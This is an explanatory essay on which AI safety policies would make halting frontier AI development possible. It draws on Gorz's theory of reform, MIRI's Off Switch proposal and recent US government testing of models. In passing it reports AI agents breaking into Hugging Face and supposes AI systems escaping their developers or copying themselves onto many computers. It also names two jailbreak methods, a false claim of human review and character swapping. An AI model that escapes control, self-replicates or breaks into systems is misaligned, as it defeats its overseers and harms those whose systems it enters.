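# Which AI safety policies make it possible to halt frontier development, and which make it harder

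## How can a reform strengthen the system it is meant to correct?

Frontier AI development is the training, testing and internal use of general-purpose AI models at or beyond the current best. A small number of companies do most of it. Policies that aim to make it safer include tests for dangerous capabilities, company pledges, licences, tracking of the chips that models run on, liability for harm, disclosure laws and moratoria. Most debate about these policies concerns the harm each would prevent, but they also differ in how they affect the possibility of a halt, meaning an enforced stop to frontier development. A policy may give someone outside the companies the knowledge or authority to impose a halt, make a halt harder to impose later, or do both. It may make a halt harder, for example, by giving the companies official approval or by leading more people to depend on their products.

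Socialists have argued for over a century about how a measure that improves an institution can also protect it, and campaigners against prisons have more recently turned that argument into practical tests. Their vocabulary can be applied to AI policy with some adjustment.

### Two kinds of reform

Socialists disagreed over whether capitalism would yield to gradual improvement or only to revolution. In *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy*, the legal scholar Amna Akbar (2023) quotes Rosa Luxemburg's classic argument that people who choose legislation over revolution are pursuing a different goal, though they may think they are taking a slower road to the same one. But a party that refuses every partial gain has little to do until the revolution comes.

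The Austrian-French writer André Gorz tried to avoid this choice in *Strategy for Labor*, published in French in 1964 and in English in 1967. Western Europe was in its long post-war boom, and the collapse that communist parties had predicted for thirty years had not happened. *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (Engler and Engler, 2021) collects the passages in which Gorz criticised left-wing leaders who distrusted small victories because they feared that real improvements in workers' lives would "reinforce the system and render it more bearable". Gorz called this fossilised thinking. He argued that workers were not strong enough to take everything at once, and that a movement that refused partial gains would never become strong enough. But he thought the danger was real, and he dealt with it by distinguishing two sorts of reform.

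Gorz calls a reform reformist if its backers drop any demand, however pressing, that is "incompatible with the preservation of the system". Backers of a non-reformist reform start from what people need and work out what change in power would allow those needs to be met. The reform must give workers some power they did not have before, which they can use in later struggles. It need not overthrow the system, and Gorz accepted that if revolution was out of reach, so were reforms that would immediately destroy capitalism.

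Gorz gives the example of a movement that demands 500,000 new homes a year. The state could meet the demand by subsidising private builders and guaranteeing their profits out of taxes, which would strengthen the building industry. Or it could expropriate the landowners and build the same number of homes as a public service, which would remove an important source of private wealth. Gorz concluded that the same demand could be "neo-capitalist or anti-capitalist", depending on how the state met it.

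Gorz also cared about how people won a reform and who controlled it afterwards. Engler and Engler give the example of a raise of a dollar an hour, which teaches workers something about their own strength if they win it in a bitter strike but not if they receive it as a gift. Akbar notes that Gorz distinguished subordinate power, which lets workers take part in decisions, from autonomous power, which lets them challenge the premises on which management decides. A seat on an advisory committee usually gives workers subordinate power. Even workers' control of production, the reform Gorz prized most, could lose its force if a government decreed it and bureaucrats ran it. He also thought opponents could weaken any victory over time unless the movement quickly built on it.

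A reform can strengthen the system it targets in fairly ordinary ways. Supporters stop campaigning after a partial win, and Engler and Engler note that some never return. Politicians take the credit. Experienced organisers take jobs administering the new scheme and stop applying pressure from outside. Akbar, drawing on Thomas Mathiesen, a sociologist who campaigned against prisons in Norway, adds that a reform gives hope to the people the system treats badly, and some of them may come to defend the system.

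### Money, reach and legitimacy

Prison abolitionists want to end imprisonment, and in many cases policing, and to build other ways of dealing with harm. They have a particular reason to be wary of reform. Reformers who wanted a better system of punishment created the prison, as the abolitionist writer Angela Davis points out in a passage that Akbar cites. Ruth Wilson Gilmore, another leading abolitionist, adopted Gorz's term and asked for changes that "unravel rather than widen the net of social control through criminalization".

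Stahly-Butts and Akbar (2022), in *Reforms for Radicals?*, write that abolitionists aim to take "resources, legitimacy, and power" away from the criminal legal system, and they turn this aim into five questions about a proposed measure. Does it shrink the system that does the harm? Does it rely on a different way of organising political, economic or social life? Does it move power to the people most directly affected? Does it acknowledge and repair past harm? Does it improve those people's material conditions, or at least not worsen them? A shorter test is whether the measure adds money, reach or legitimacy to the institution.

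Police body cameras, one of the three cases that Stahly-Butts and Akbar discuss, are meant as a check on the police, but they can increase a force's budget, reach and legitimacy. Buying cameras, storing footage and hiring staff to handle it takes money, and if that money goes to the police, their budget grows. Akbar notes that the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, which Democrats in Congress introduced in June 2020 after a Minneapolis officer murdered Floyd, promoted body cameras and also committed hundreds of millions of dollars to the police. The cameras extend police reach because they point away from the officer and record the public. A force that wears them can also tell its critics that it has dealt with the problem, and can treat the next killing as the fault of one officer whom the footage will expose.

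Whether cameras shift any power depends on who controls the footage. If the police decide what to release and when, residents may never see it. If an independent body holds the footage, has to publish it and can discipline officers based on it, people outside the force have gained something they can use. Footage may also help a family prove what happened, which is at least a start on repair. If cameras make officers less violent, they pass the last question however badly they do on the others, but only measurement can show whether they have that effect. So the police-run version does badly on money and legitimacy, might reduce violence, and would shift more power if a legislature put someone else in charge of the footage. Such mixed results are normal, and Stahly-Butts and Akbar expect few reforms to meet all five of their conditions.

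Akbar's article of the following year relies less on a checklist. She treats reform as a struggle over power, in which the choice of measure matters less than who fights for it and what they can do afterwards. She argues that lawyers and officials tend to see reform as a technical repair, made by experts to a state that is neutral between competing interests. A non-reformist reform, in her sense, undermines an existing set of relations, points towards a different one, and builds the organised strength of the people who want the change. She therefore favours campaigns that sharpen conflict, work outside courts and legislatures as well as inside them, and leave behind organisations able to govern.

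Akbar's reading of the 2020 police bill follows from this. In one version, democracy worked. Protesters forced Congress to go further than it otherwise would have, and within weeks the House passed a bill that banned chokeholds and no-knock warrants and narrowed officers' immunity from lawsuits. Akbar also tells a darker version, in which the sponsors knew the bill would not become law, and offering it drew energy away from the protests and replaced the demand to cut police budgets with conventional police reform. But police unions opposed the bill and President Trump promised to veto it, which is odd if it mainly protected the police. Perhaps it would have hurt individual officers while strengthening the police as an institution. If so, calling the bill "reformist" leaves out the effect it would have had on those officers.

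### Does the distinction sort anything?

In *Reforming Abolition*, Daniel Fryer, who teaches law and philosophy at the University of Michigan, argues that Gorz's distinction between reformist and non-reformist reforms gives abolitionists no way of telling good reforms from bad, though he is sympathetic to much of what they want. Ending cash bail looks non-reformist because it keeps poor defendants out of jail before trial, but it also looks reformist because it makes the system seem fairer when it imprisons people after a conviction. A law that makes police officers carry personal liability insurance might restrain them, or it might improve the public image of the police. Arguably, Fryer says, anything short of eliminating an institution could legitimise it, and an incremental change that exposes the institution's flaws could set off a movement to get rid of it. If so, abolitionists have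 only replaced one term that is hard to pin down with another.

Fryer also objects that rejecting reformist reforms harms people. Some abolitionists oppose commuting death sentences to life without parole, and Gilmore opposed Proposition 47, a California measure under which courts cut the sentences of nearly 4,700 prisoners and freed them in its first three years. Fryer finds it hard to see why anyone should leave those people in prison for the sake of a goal that many abolitionists admit they may never reach. He also thinks the strategy misjudges how movements grow, since modest reforms can bring people together and ambitious ones can divide them or lead them to drop out. The history of regulation offers some evidence about which happens more often.

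The writers Fryer criticises already answer part of his objection. Akbar concedes that the lines are blurry and says that any verdict requires an analysis of conditions at a particular time and place. Engler and Engler claim only that the idea leads to better arguments about strategy. A stronger reply starts from Fryer's own examples. In the bail case, the two descriptions refer to different effects: fewer people in jail before trial, and more public trust in the sentences that follow. Both effects can be real, and evidence can bear on each. The problem comes from combining them into one label. If we assess them separately, we can ask how large each effect is and what would have happened without the reform. This also greatly weakens the worry that everything short of abolition legitimises the system, because some measures legitimise it much more than others.

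The reply does not refute Fryer's point about victims. A measure that entrenches an institution a little and frees thousands of people may well be worth having. Gorz's distinction helps to show when a reform entrenches an institution, but it gives no rule for deciding when to accept that.

Whether a reform strengthens the system is therefore a matter of degree, and the answer can change with circumstances. Akbar imagines a coalition that asks for a five per cent cut in a police budget of several billion dollars. One member group sees the cut as a step towards abolition, while another sees it as a way to return the police to a proper size and restore their reputation. The law would be the same for both, but its long-run effect would depend heavily on which group was still organised a few years later. Mathiesen argued that better schooling and health care for prisoners might undermine the prison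 in Norway, because the Norwegian state promises decent welfare to everyone and a prison cannot deliver it. In a country that makes no such promise, the same services might only make prisons look humane. A successful reform can also come to limit later demands. Davis describes how workers fought to shorten the working day from fifteen hours to twelve, then ten, then eight, and complains that people have since become fixated on eight.

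### What carries over to AI

For AI, "the system" is the companies racing to build more capable models, the investors who fund the race, and the governments that back it. In Real Life's *Fixing to Die*, Jack Bandy asked the abolitionist question about earlier technology companies: Facebook, Google, Amazon and Uber. He thought their harms came from their products and business model, so reform would only bring the same harms back in new forms. If the harms were accidents, he reasoned, more content moderators, better privacy features and new antitrust laws might prevent them. He welcomed the antitrust bills then before Congress, but as a beginning.

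A critic of frontier AI can similarly argue that if the danger comes from the race itself, rules that make each company a little more careful do not remove it. But people disagree about whether the race is the source of the danger. Someone who thinks the danger lies in particular mistakes that good engineering and good rules can correct has much less reason to distrust safety rules that let development continue.

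The analogy is also weak in several places. Abolitionists want to eliminate prisons, whereas many people who want someone to be able to halt AI development want a conditional stop. They think development should pause if models pass some level of danger, or until researchers can show that they can control what they build, and that it could then resume. For them, a rule that makes safe development respectable is a defeat only if development stays respectable after it becomes unsafe and the authorities cannot withdraw their approval.

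Time is also shorter for AI policy than it was for Gorz, who had in mind a long series of battles, each of which would leave the workers a little stronger. The Red Nation, an Indigenous organisation that adopted his idea, was already uneasy about the timetable. In its 2021 manifesto, quoted in Democracy Uprising's *Making Our Demands Both Practical and Visionary*, it admitted that the movement did not yet have the capacity for revolution and added that "we have very little time to get there". The problem is worse for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years, because a reform that would take two decades to build up a strong regulator is of little use to them. The short timetable also strengthens Fryer's complaint, since a modest rule that catches one dangerous model next year could be worth more than a strong rule that comes too late.

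Gorz distrusted reforms that governments install and administer, but a halt to AI development would almost certainly need governments, since they can send inspectors and enforce a ban. Some of those governments are also the industry's customers and sponsors. There is also no obvious counterpart to the organised workers Gorz relied on. Akbar treats the lack of such a movement in the United States as a central difficulty even for her own programme. For AI, Gorz's question therefore has to be broader: does anyone outside the companies gain power over development, and would they have their own reasons not to use it?

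An AI policy needs two separate assessments. The first covers halting capacity, which is the information, legal authority, physical means and ability to persist that a halt would require. The second covers entrenchment, which is the policy's tendency to make development harder to stop later by giving it legitimacy, legal protection or people who depend on it. For example, an inspectorate might have the power to enter any data centre and be funded by fees on the companies it inspects. Its staff would learn things that outsiders could not, which adds to halting capacity. They would also lose their funding if the companies stopped development, which adds to entrenchment. Neither effect cancels the other. Someone who thinks a halt would be a disaster, because it would delay medical advances or give a hostile state the lead, can make the same two assessments and prefer the opposite results.

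Many policies would stop something other than frontier development. To train a model, a company runs a very large number of chips, often for weeks or months, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. It releases the model later, by letting customers use it or by publishing those numbers for anyone to download. A government that blocks a release keeps the public from using the model, which may prevent a good deal of harm, but the company still has it. Its engineers can go on testing the model, use it to write code and use it in research towards its successor, and a thief can still steal it. A ban on new training runs would by itself leave existing models on sale. Blocking releases could also limit training, because a company that cannot sell its models will sooner or later struggle to pay for new ones, but investors or a friendly government may cover the gap.

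## What would it take to halt frontier AI development?

Nobody can halt frontier development today by pressing a button. Developers can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many machines, and according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), they have no single off switch. The controls that companies are building only stop a running AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own). After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI told its staff to pause any agent that sets off an alarm, unless they find within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. Whoever runs the agents can reverse these measures, and the developer can keep training a more capable model while the agents are stopped.

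### MIRI's Off Switch

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI paper by Barnett and Scher (2025), uses the name Off Switch for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. That authority could be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The Off Switch could allow stops of different lengths or for different activities, and an early version might work only inside the United States.

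Barnett and Scher want a halt but accept that governments are not ready to impose one, so they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt". Building an off-switch would not commit anyone to using it, and they hope for support from people who doubt the extinction argument but worry about terrorism or war. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the off-switch is the capability to impose strict limits if the political will appears, and that building it would not shut down all AI development (transcript on openparliament.ca).

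If governments used the switch, Barnett and Scher expect up to three stages. Governments might first have to handle an emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped its developer. They would then impose a pause of months or years while they negotiated, followed by a moratorium of years or longer. This goes further than halting frontier development, because it would also cover the use of existing models that turned out to be dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* of the work adds that narrow AI systems, such as those used in medical research, would probably stay legal.

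Halting frontier AI development has no close precedent. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons. But Barnett and Scher concede that such technologies often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful up to the point where they think progress has to stop. AI chips also have many harmless uses, so inspectors would have to look more closely at what people do with them.

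Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments might respond as AI becomes more capable. In Off Switch and Halt, countries jointly build the ability to halt AI development and eventually use it. In a US National Project, the American government takes over development and races to superintelligence so that it can control everyone else's AI. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies make most of the decisions. In Threat of Sabotage, the United States and China keep each other's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage any project that exceeds it.

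| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgments, not measurements. The "low" ratings in the top row apply to a halt that works, and the difficulty of achieving one is listed separately as a drawback. A fairer comparison would allow for a halt that collapses after two years. The "high" rating for loss of control under Light-Touch rests on their view that humans will lose control of superintelligence by default. A reader who expects companies to solve that problem as they go would rate the row quite differently. Even in MIRI's own ratings, the halt does no better than Light-Touch on lock-in, which means a harmful regime or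 set of values that nobody can later undo.

Under Threat of Sabotage, each country would have to see what the other was building and be able to sabotage it in time. Barnett and Scher think this could require so much mutual monitoring that the result would resemble an Off Switch.

### The technical parts

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates three activities that a government might have to restrict. Training produces the model. Post-training changes a trained model, often at much lower cost, and can add new abilities. Inference is running the model, whether to answer customers or to write code for its successor. Limits on training may be enough if no existing model is dangerous. But if a company already has a model that can do AI research by itself, the government also has to control how the company runs it, because the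 model might find cheaper ways to train the next one.

The measures they list fall into six groups.

| Kind of measure | Examples | What it helps to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Shipment records, registered data centres, inspections | All three activities, since each needs chips |
| Controlling chip manufacture | Limits on chipmaking equipment, inspection or closure of factories | Mainly future training |
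| Monitoring compute | Limits on computation per model, controls at data centres or inside chips | Large training runs, and other work if monitors can tell one job from another |
| Monitoring developers | Capability reports, outside tests, auditors, whistleblowers, espionage | All three, by revealing what companies have and what they plan |
| Limiting the spread of models | Protection against theft, limits on open release | Inference and post-training by anyone who gets a copy |
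| Controlling research | Bans on some research into more efficient AI, tracking of key researchers | Training on too few chips for monitors to notice |

Barnett and colleagues grade 35 measures by technological readiness. In 2025, 15 faced no technological hurdle, 12 needed significant work, and eight lacked even a working prototype. Governments could already follow chip shipments, inspect data centres and protect whistleblowers. The eight without a prototype include chips that report their own location and software that reliably monitors AI work. Delay makes some of the easy measures harder. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so officials who start counting late would have many more chips to find.

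Technical readiness is also a poor guide to whether a free country should adopt a policy. Tracking where leading AI researchers work, and for whom, gets the top grade for readiness because it needs no new technology, but it would be an extraordinary step to take against people who have committed no crime.

Stopping a large training run is easier than stopping an AI system that has copied itself onto thousands of private computers, because the training run takes place in buildings that officials can find. For a system that has spread this way, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid or disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, but they are unsure that anything would work.

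### Five questions to ask of any policy

Most of these measures achieve little unless somebody has the legal authority to order a stop and enough support to maintain it. Barnett and Scher ask whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under what powers. The technical, legal and institutional requirements, and the worry that reforms can strengthen what they are meant to correct, lead to five questions about any policy.

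1. Does it show the state who is training what, and where?
2. Does it let someone outside the company say no before harm occurs, and what happens if nobody acts?
3. Can someone physically carry out the order?
4. Can the stop last for years and reach other countries?
5. Whose interests and power does it strengthen?

The first four measure halting capacity and the fifth measures entrenchment.

Halting development requires power over training, not only over releases. In June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release, but Anthropic had already trained the model. What happens when nobody acts matters nearly as much as who holds the power. Suppose an agency has 30 days to object to a training run but too few staff to review most of them. It will approve almost everything if silence counts as consent,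 and stop almost everything if silence counts as refusal. The second rule also gives companies a good reason to lobby for a bigger budget for the agency.

A policy's effect on interests and power depends on who gains money, standing or influence from it, and whether they would lose it in a halt. These interests can make a halt easier. For example, inspectors with secure public funding lose nothing when a company has to stop, and they may build careers on being willing to stop one.

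How much a policy adds to halting capacity does not determine how much it entrenches development. A law that confined frontier training to six registered data centres under government guard would add a great deal to halting capacity, because officials would know where the chips were and could cut the power. It could also entrench development heavily. The army would probably start using the same sites, nearby towns would come to depend on them for jobs and taxes, and the companies could tell the public that the government watches over their work. A law that issued safety certificates shielding companies from lawsuits, but created no inspectors, would entrench development without making a halt easier. Legal protection for employees who report dangers would add a little halting capacity and hardly any entrenchment.

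### One order, from detection to enforcement abroad

Suppose Congress has given an agency the power to stop training runs that it judges too dangerous. In March the agency learns that a company is training a new model on 100,000 chips at sites in two states. Tests of the previous model suggest that the new one will be able to do most AI research without human help.

To halt a training run, an agency has to know that it is happening. Sales records may show where the chips are, but not whether they are training a model, running an old one for customers or forecasting the weather. To find that out, the agency needs inspectors of its own, reports from the company or an employee who is willing to talk. Without these, it will probably learn about the run only when the company announces the finished model. It could still block the release then, but the training would be over.

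If an agency orders a company to stop a training run, the company could sue. The company would win if the law lets the government act only after a model has hurt someone. If the law covers expected harm but a judge suspends the order until the trial, the run may well finish first, since a lawsuit can take years. Congress could prevent this by requiring companies to get permission before starting a run, because the chips would then sit idle during any delay.

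If the order survives in court, someone has to go to both sites and stop the training. The company will have saved copies of the half-trained model, and it could load one onto rented chips and continue training. So the order has to cover the copies and the firms that rent out chips, as well as the two sites. Officials also need a way to stop the training without shutting down everything else at the sites. If the sites run software for hospitals and banks, an agency that can only cut the power will be reluctant to do so.

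By September the run has stopped and the pressure to restart it is growing. Investors are losing money, an election is coming, and some of the company's researchers have taken jobs overseas. Other researchers find ways to train an equally capable model on fewer chips, so a rule written for runs on 100,000 chips may miss one on 20,000. To keep the halt in place, the agency needs a budget that the company's allies in Congress cannot easily cut and a chip threshold that it can lower on its own authority.

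A halt also requires cooperation from other countries. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could stop first and use its companies' lead to negotiate with other countries, but that China would have to stop at the same time if the lead is small. A treaty would need a list of forbidden activities, inspections and agreed responses to cheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Without an arrangement of this kind, an American order to halt delays a model only until someone builds it in another country.

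Other governments may have more reason to join a halt than people often assume. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses invented numbers to describe the choice facing two rival countries. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. If your rival is racing, racing is the better choice because it lowers the risk from 60 per cent to 50. But if your rival is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10 per cent to 50, which is worth it only if you value winning very highly. Each country's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and inspections help by letting each see that the other is holding back. Carlsmith points out that a government that does not believe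 in the danger may race whatever its rival does.

The order fails if any one of these elements is missing. But even a short halt may be worthwhile. In a discussion of Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, offered an initial guess that a one-year pause around the time AI matches human abilities would provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If he is roughly right, an American order that held for a single year could matter a good deal, even without a treaty.

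### Building the power before deciding to use it

Support for having the option to halt goes well beyond people who want to use it. In a June 2026 post quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

The argument for building an option early has a simple structure. Let *p* be the chance that a halt turns out to be necessary and *L* the loss that a successful halt would prevent. Let *q₁* be the chance that a halt succeeds if governments have prepared for it, and *q₀* the chance if they have not. Let *C* be the cost of preparing and *M* the expected harm from misuse of the new powers. Preparing is worthwhile if

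*p* × (*q₁* − *q₀*) × *L* > *C* + *M*.

If the chance of needing a halt is 10 per cent, and preparation raises the chance of it succeeding from 20 to 50 per cent, then preparing is worth 3 per cent of *L*. That is a very large amount to someone who thinks *L* might be the human race.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the best-developed case of this kind, though for the capacity to regulate in general. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that some government oversight is inevitable, and that a competent regulator takes years to build. A government that waits for proof of danger will then have to hire experts, set up secure channels for information and write rules all at once. So they want governments to avoid heavy regulation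 for now and spend almost without limit on preparing. They argue that this spending would be justified even if there were a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money.

Winter and Bullock do not want a halt. They call a treaty against frontier development and a moratorium on building data centres bad ideas, and they expect neither to become law soon in the United States or Europe. They still agree with MIRI on early preparation, but the agreement is narrower than it first appears. They want companies to report on their models, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and governments to test models, hire better people and help companies guard against theft. Nearly all of these measures would help a government monitor AI development, but none would let an official refuse a training run or shut down a data centre.

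They deliberately leave out emergency powers because they fear how a government might use them. In their view, the US Department of War has already abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Bullock (2026) makes a shorter version of the argument and admits that he cannot promise nobody will abuse new authorities either.

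Leaving those powers out keeps *M* small, but it also lowers *q₁*, because the government would know more but still have to ask the legislature for the power to act. Winter and Bullock themselves point out, when arguing against hastily overriding state AI laws, that only 27 bills became law in the US Congress in 2023. A government that had followed their advice might see the danger but have to wait a year for a vote.

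Carlsmith also wants to "build the brakes", but adds that someone has to be able to end a halt. Every year of delay does harm if safe superintelligence would cure diseases or prevent other disasters. He puts the yearly death rate at about 0.75 per cent and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 per cent. On those figures, another year's delay must lower the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. MIRI, which expects that safety research could take decades, would keep a halt in place much longer.

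### Could the state be the greater danger?

*M* is small in the optimistic version of the option argument, but the writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks it is large. He argues that politicians gain little from preventing harms that fall abroad or after they leave office, but a lot from favouring well-organised groups and from military strength. So he expects governments to slow private AI down while they push ahead with weapons, surveillance and propaganda. He thinks they did something similar when they raced to build nuclear weapons and cracked down on civilian nuclear power.

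Tabarrok also thinks campaigners cannot control how the policies they win turn out. American environmentalists got the National Environmental Policy Act in the 1970s, and he complains that it now has exemptions for oil and gas projects but not for solar and wind farms.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes a related case through short stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In one, a new agency rations computing power to reduce extinction risk. It regularly approves requests from leading AI companies and defence contractors, whose paperwork it understands, but rejects those from a small group that wants to study how models work. In another, the United States bans most AI work, researchers move to countries such as India and Australia, and within four years the world faces the same danger with less cautious people in charge. In a third, licences for large models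 eliminate freely available ones and leave three corporations running most of the economy. 1a3orn presents these as patterns and doesn't claim they will all happen. The stories illustrate ways a regulator could go wrong, but they aren't evidence of how often this happens.

A commenter, cousin_it, asked Tabarrok why anyone should distrust governments for thinking only as far as the next election but trust firms that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners do care about the future, because it affects what they can sell their assets for. A farmer about to retire won't ruin the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. But the price of an AI company reflects very little of the harm it might do to everyone else, and Tabarrok concedes that firms' incentives are badly wrong in important ways.

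Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, observed that governments can work on AI whether or not they regulate it. An army, for example, can buy AI weapons without a licensing law. This greatly narrows the objection. A power to halt could still make things worse if a government used it to close the private laboratories and then hired their staff and took over their chips. That would resemble MIRI's US National Project, which Barnett and Scher rate "high" for three of their four dangers.

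MIRI proposes that countries build the Off Switch early and jointly, with the same obligations for each, so that no single government controls it. MIRI considers the danger of authoritarian lock-in relatively low in that case, and more severe if one country wins the race and then halts everyone else. Carlsmith is less comfortable, and lists the concentration of power among his main worries about international restraint, especially if the body that stops dangerous work also decides which projects may go ahead. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would be a "significant expansion of international governmental authority", but expect governments would have to intrude much further if they waited until dangerous AI was in use.

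Kokotajlo shares some of Tabarrok's fears. He thought the tests and safety measures under discussion in 2024 might produce a pause that spared the largest companies, and he said his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. He concluded that the design of regulation matters more than the amount. He wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. He also saw some appeal in a simple pause, because lobbyists would find it harder to distort than a complicated rule.

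How much all this matters depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in the same discussion that people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent may no longer be natural allies of those who put it above 80, because the controls the second group wants could themselves lead to totalitarianism. Wei Dai, another participant, whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, thinks instead that advanced AI makes totalitarianism more likely, and he supports a pause partly to gain time to prevent it.

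If a law stops companies but exempts the military, the military can continue frontier development. Given this objection, the questions about information, authority and physical means have to cover the state's own projects too. A domestic agency is unlikely to search its own country's military laboratories thoroughly. Inspectors from a rival country would want to, which gives people who distrust their own government a reason to support a treaty with inspections.

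## Do tests for dangerous capabilities lead to a stop?

An official who wanted to halt a training run would need evidence that the model was dangerous, and much of that evidence would come from testing. A capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. The United States and Britain both have government offices that run such tests. A bad result leads to a halt only if someone has decided beforehand which results are unacceptable, an official has the power to act, and the law requires that official to use it.

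### How a government test works

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it.

Companies voluntarily give their models to CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do so in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 and have since updated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. With the May agreements, CAISI had every major American developer on board, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then it had completed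 more than 40 evaluations, some on models that had not been released.

Developers often give testers a version of the model whose safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) have been weakened or removed. This lets testers find out what the model can do, as well as what it will agree to do for a customer. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

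The results go to the company and to other parts of the government. NIST describes the benefits as shared information, a better government understanding of what AI can do, and "voluntary product improvements". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen.

Suppose CAISI found that an unreleased model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Its staff would tell the company, which might add safeguards or postpone the release. They would also tell colleagues in other agencies, who might persuade a Cabinet member to act. But the company could decide that the testers were wrong, release the model and keep training the next one.

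The US government tests both cars and AI, but it sets national standards only for cars. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes how the federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and draws on it to set those standards.

### Has a result ever stopped a model?

There is no public record of a CAISI result that stopped a training run. The best-documented effect of its tests is that companies fix specific faults. For example, CAISI's work with Anthropic showed that users could get past a model's safeguards by claiming a human had already reviewed something or by swapping characters in the text. SecureWorld notes that Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

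The American government has taken a leading model off the market, though. Five Democratic senators give the dates in a letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees in the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the order on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after talks with the administration.

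CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the order. But Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence, and that the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff and the Treasury secretary. CAISI also had little part in the GPT-5.6 decision. The department did not give its reason for the June order at the time. According to the senators, the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's refusals.

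The department could act quickly because it already had the legal power to do so. According to a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), that power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is unrelated to testing agreements. The order concerned access to two finished models. Barring a company's foreign engineers from using its models might slow its research if the restriction lasted, but nothing in the senators' account suggests that Anthropic had to stop training.

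The senators asked the administration what standard it applies, which officials decide, and how a company can appeal. They also asked how it distinguishes between an isolated jailbreak, a fault the company can fix, and a capability too dangerous to allow. That distinction matters because British testers have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have examined, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A rule that banned any model with a known jailbreak would have banned all of them. Without a written threshold, an official can treat the same kind of fault as an emergency at one company and as routine at another.

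### The loss of publication

In the same month, CAISI largely stopped publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally. The pause may not have covered everything. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) describes Representative Ro Khanna's complaint in August about what CAISI's latest work on Chinese models left out.

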